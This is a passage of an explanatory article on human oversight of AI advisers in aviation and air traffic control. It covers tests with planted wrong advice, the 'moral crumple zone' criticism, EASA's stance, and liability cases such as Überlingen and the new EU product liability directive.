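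This definition suits AI advice well because it requires the provider to assess more than the software. If a new AI adviser leads one controller to handle the traffic of two, the provider has to assess that change too. The quality of the assessment still depends on the evidence the provider collects. A provider could list "controller overlooks wrong advice" as a hazard, name "controller training" as the remedy and never measure whether the training works.

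A convincing simulation would start with the time available to the controller. Suppose a conflict adviser issues its advice two minutes before loss of separation. Testers would choose controllers who represent the whole workforce, including slow and recently qualified ones, and have each work with and without the adviser in normal and heavy traffic. A few recommendations would be wrong, and the controllers would not know which or how many.

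The testers would then measure how much wrong advice the controllers corrected, how much right advice they rejected and how long each decision took. They would also switch the adviser off during a busy period to see whether the controllers could manage without it. Repeating the test after some months of use would show whether controllers were checking the advice less. If the slowest controllers corrected the error with five seconds left, the provider would have good reason to redesign the tool, even if every controller had succeeded.

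### Can oversight become a formality?

Critics of human oversight rules worry that organisations will put a person in charge of a system that nobody can properly supervise, then blame that person when it fails. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Air France 447 was one of her examples.

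After examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safer than they are. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that its form of oversight works.

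Much of the experimental evidence supports this criticism, which is strongest when operators have little time and see only data that the system has already interpreted. It is weaker for controllers who know their tools' faults and can compare the advice with a separate display, since people do catch errors in those conditions.

EASA accepts part of the criticism, writing in its September paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Aviation regulators can also refuse to approve a product before anyone uses it, which most of the agencies in Green's study could not do.

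The strength of that reply depends on the evidence regulators demand. The FAA had the same power over the 737 MAX and accepted an assumption about pilots that proved wrong. Requiring tests of the human role with planted errors and realistic workload would answer Green's objection more fully than restating that the human stays in control. Regulators would also need to be willing to conclude that a role is impossible, in which case the maker would have to provide more time, automate the action to a higher standard or leave the system out.

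The pilots' association told Halldale that humans must keep "full oversight and ultimate responsibility always". Pilots have good reasons to want authority that matches their responsibility, but if they insist on ultimate responsibility for advice they have no time to check, they could end up in the position Elish describes. The association tries to avoid this by also demanding that AI systems be transparent and meet the same certification standards as other equipment.

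### Responsibility for following or rejecting advice

Under international and national rules, the captain has final authority over the aircraft. In the United States, the captain is also "directly responsible" for its operation and may break any flight rule to the extent an emergency requires. A recommendation from an AI assistant does not change this, so the captain is still responsible for the choice of airport when the assistant proposed it.

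Resolution advisories are the main exception to the captain's usual discretion. A pilot who obeys one has a clear defence if the manoeuvre turns out to have been unnecessary or causes a conflict with another aircraft. The rule settles in advance whether to obey, because nobody could judge that fairly in five seconds.

Most AI advice has no such rule, so a controller who follows wrong advice may be told that a professional should have noticed the error. If the controller rejects advice that was right, they may have to explain why they thought they knew better. The software's log makes the rejection easy to find, but the controller's reasons may not be recorded, which gives operators another reason to accept advice.

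A fair investigation would ask what the operator could have known in the time available. If the screen showed that the system had used an old wind report, and the crew had five minutes, they may deserve criticism for not looking. If the only sign of the error was in data the crew could not see, the responsibility lies with those who designed, approved or introduced the system. To judge this, investigators need a record of what the system recommended and what was on the screen and when.

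European law on incident reporting follows the principle of just culture, under which staff should not be punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable, and the principle does not prevent criminal prosecution. This protection encourages people to report cases in which they followed bad advice, so that the organisation can learn the advice was bad.

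Courts assigned blame differently in two cases involving collision avoidance. After the near-collision off Yaizu in Japan, courts convicted the trainee controller who had given the wrong instruction and the controller supervising the training. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers. The controller on duty had been working alone at night, during maintenance that had disabled some of his equipment. A bereaved father killed him before the trial. The Swiss court looked more closely than the Japanese courts at the organisation that had left the controller working in those conditions.

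Makers can also be liable under a new EU directive on defective products, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. The maker's liability to an injured person is not reduced merely because a third party's mistake, such as a pilot's failure to reject defective advice, contributed to the harm. Passengers will often claim from the airline first, which may then try to recover the money from the maker. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which EASA had considered in its 2023 roadmap.

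These arrangements all assume that an operator could have intervened, but at Level 3 there may be no operator who could. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi gives the example of an air taxi that has to change its route with no pilot aboard to approve the change. Yi argues that certifying the machine is not enough and that its authority must also be defined. EASA's September paper leaves open who would be responsible for decisions under advanced automation.

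EASA is also surveying passengers. money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reports that the questions include whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. The survey is open until 31 January 2027, according to ΠΤΗΣΗ's *Έρευνα της EASA για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις πτήσεις* (2026). Passengers will probably say yes to the intervention question. EASA can learn something about public trust from their answers, but not whether an operator who can intervene at any moment would know when to do so.
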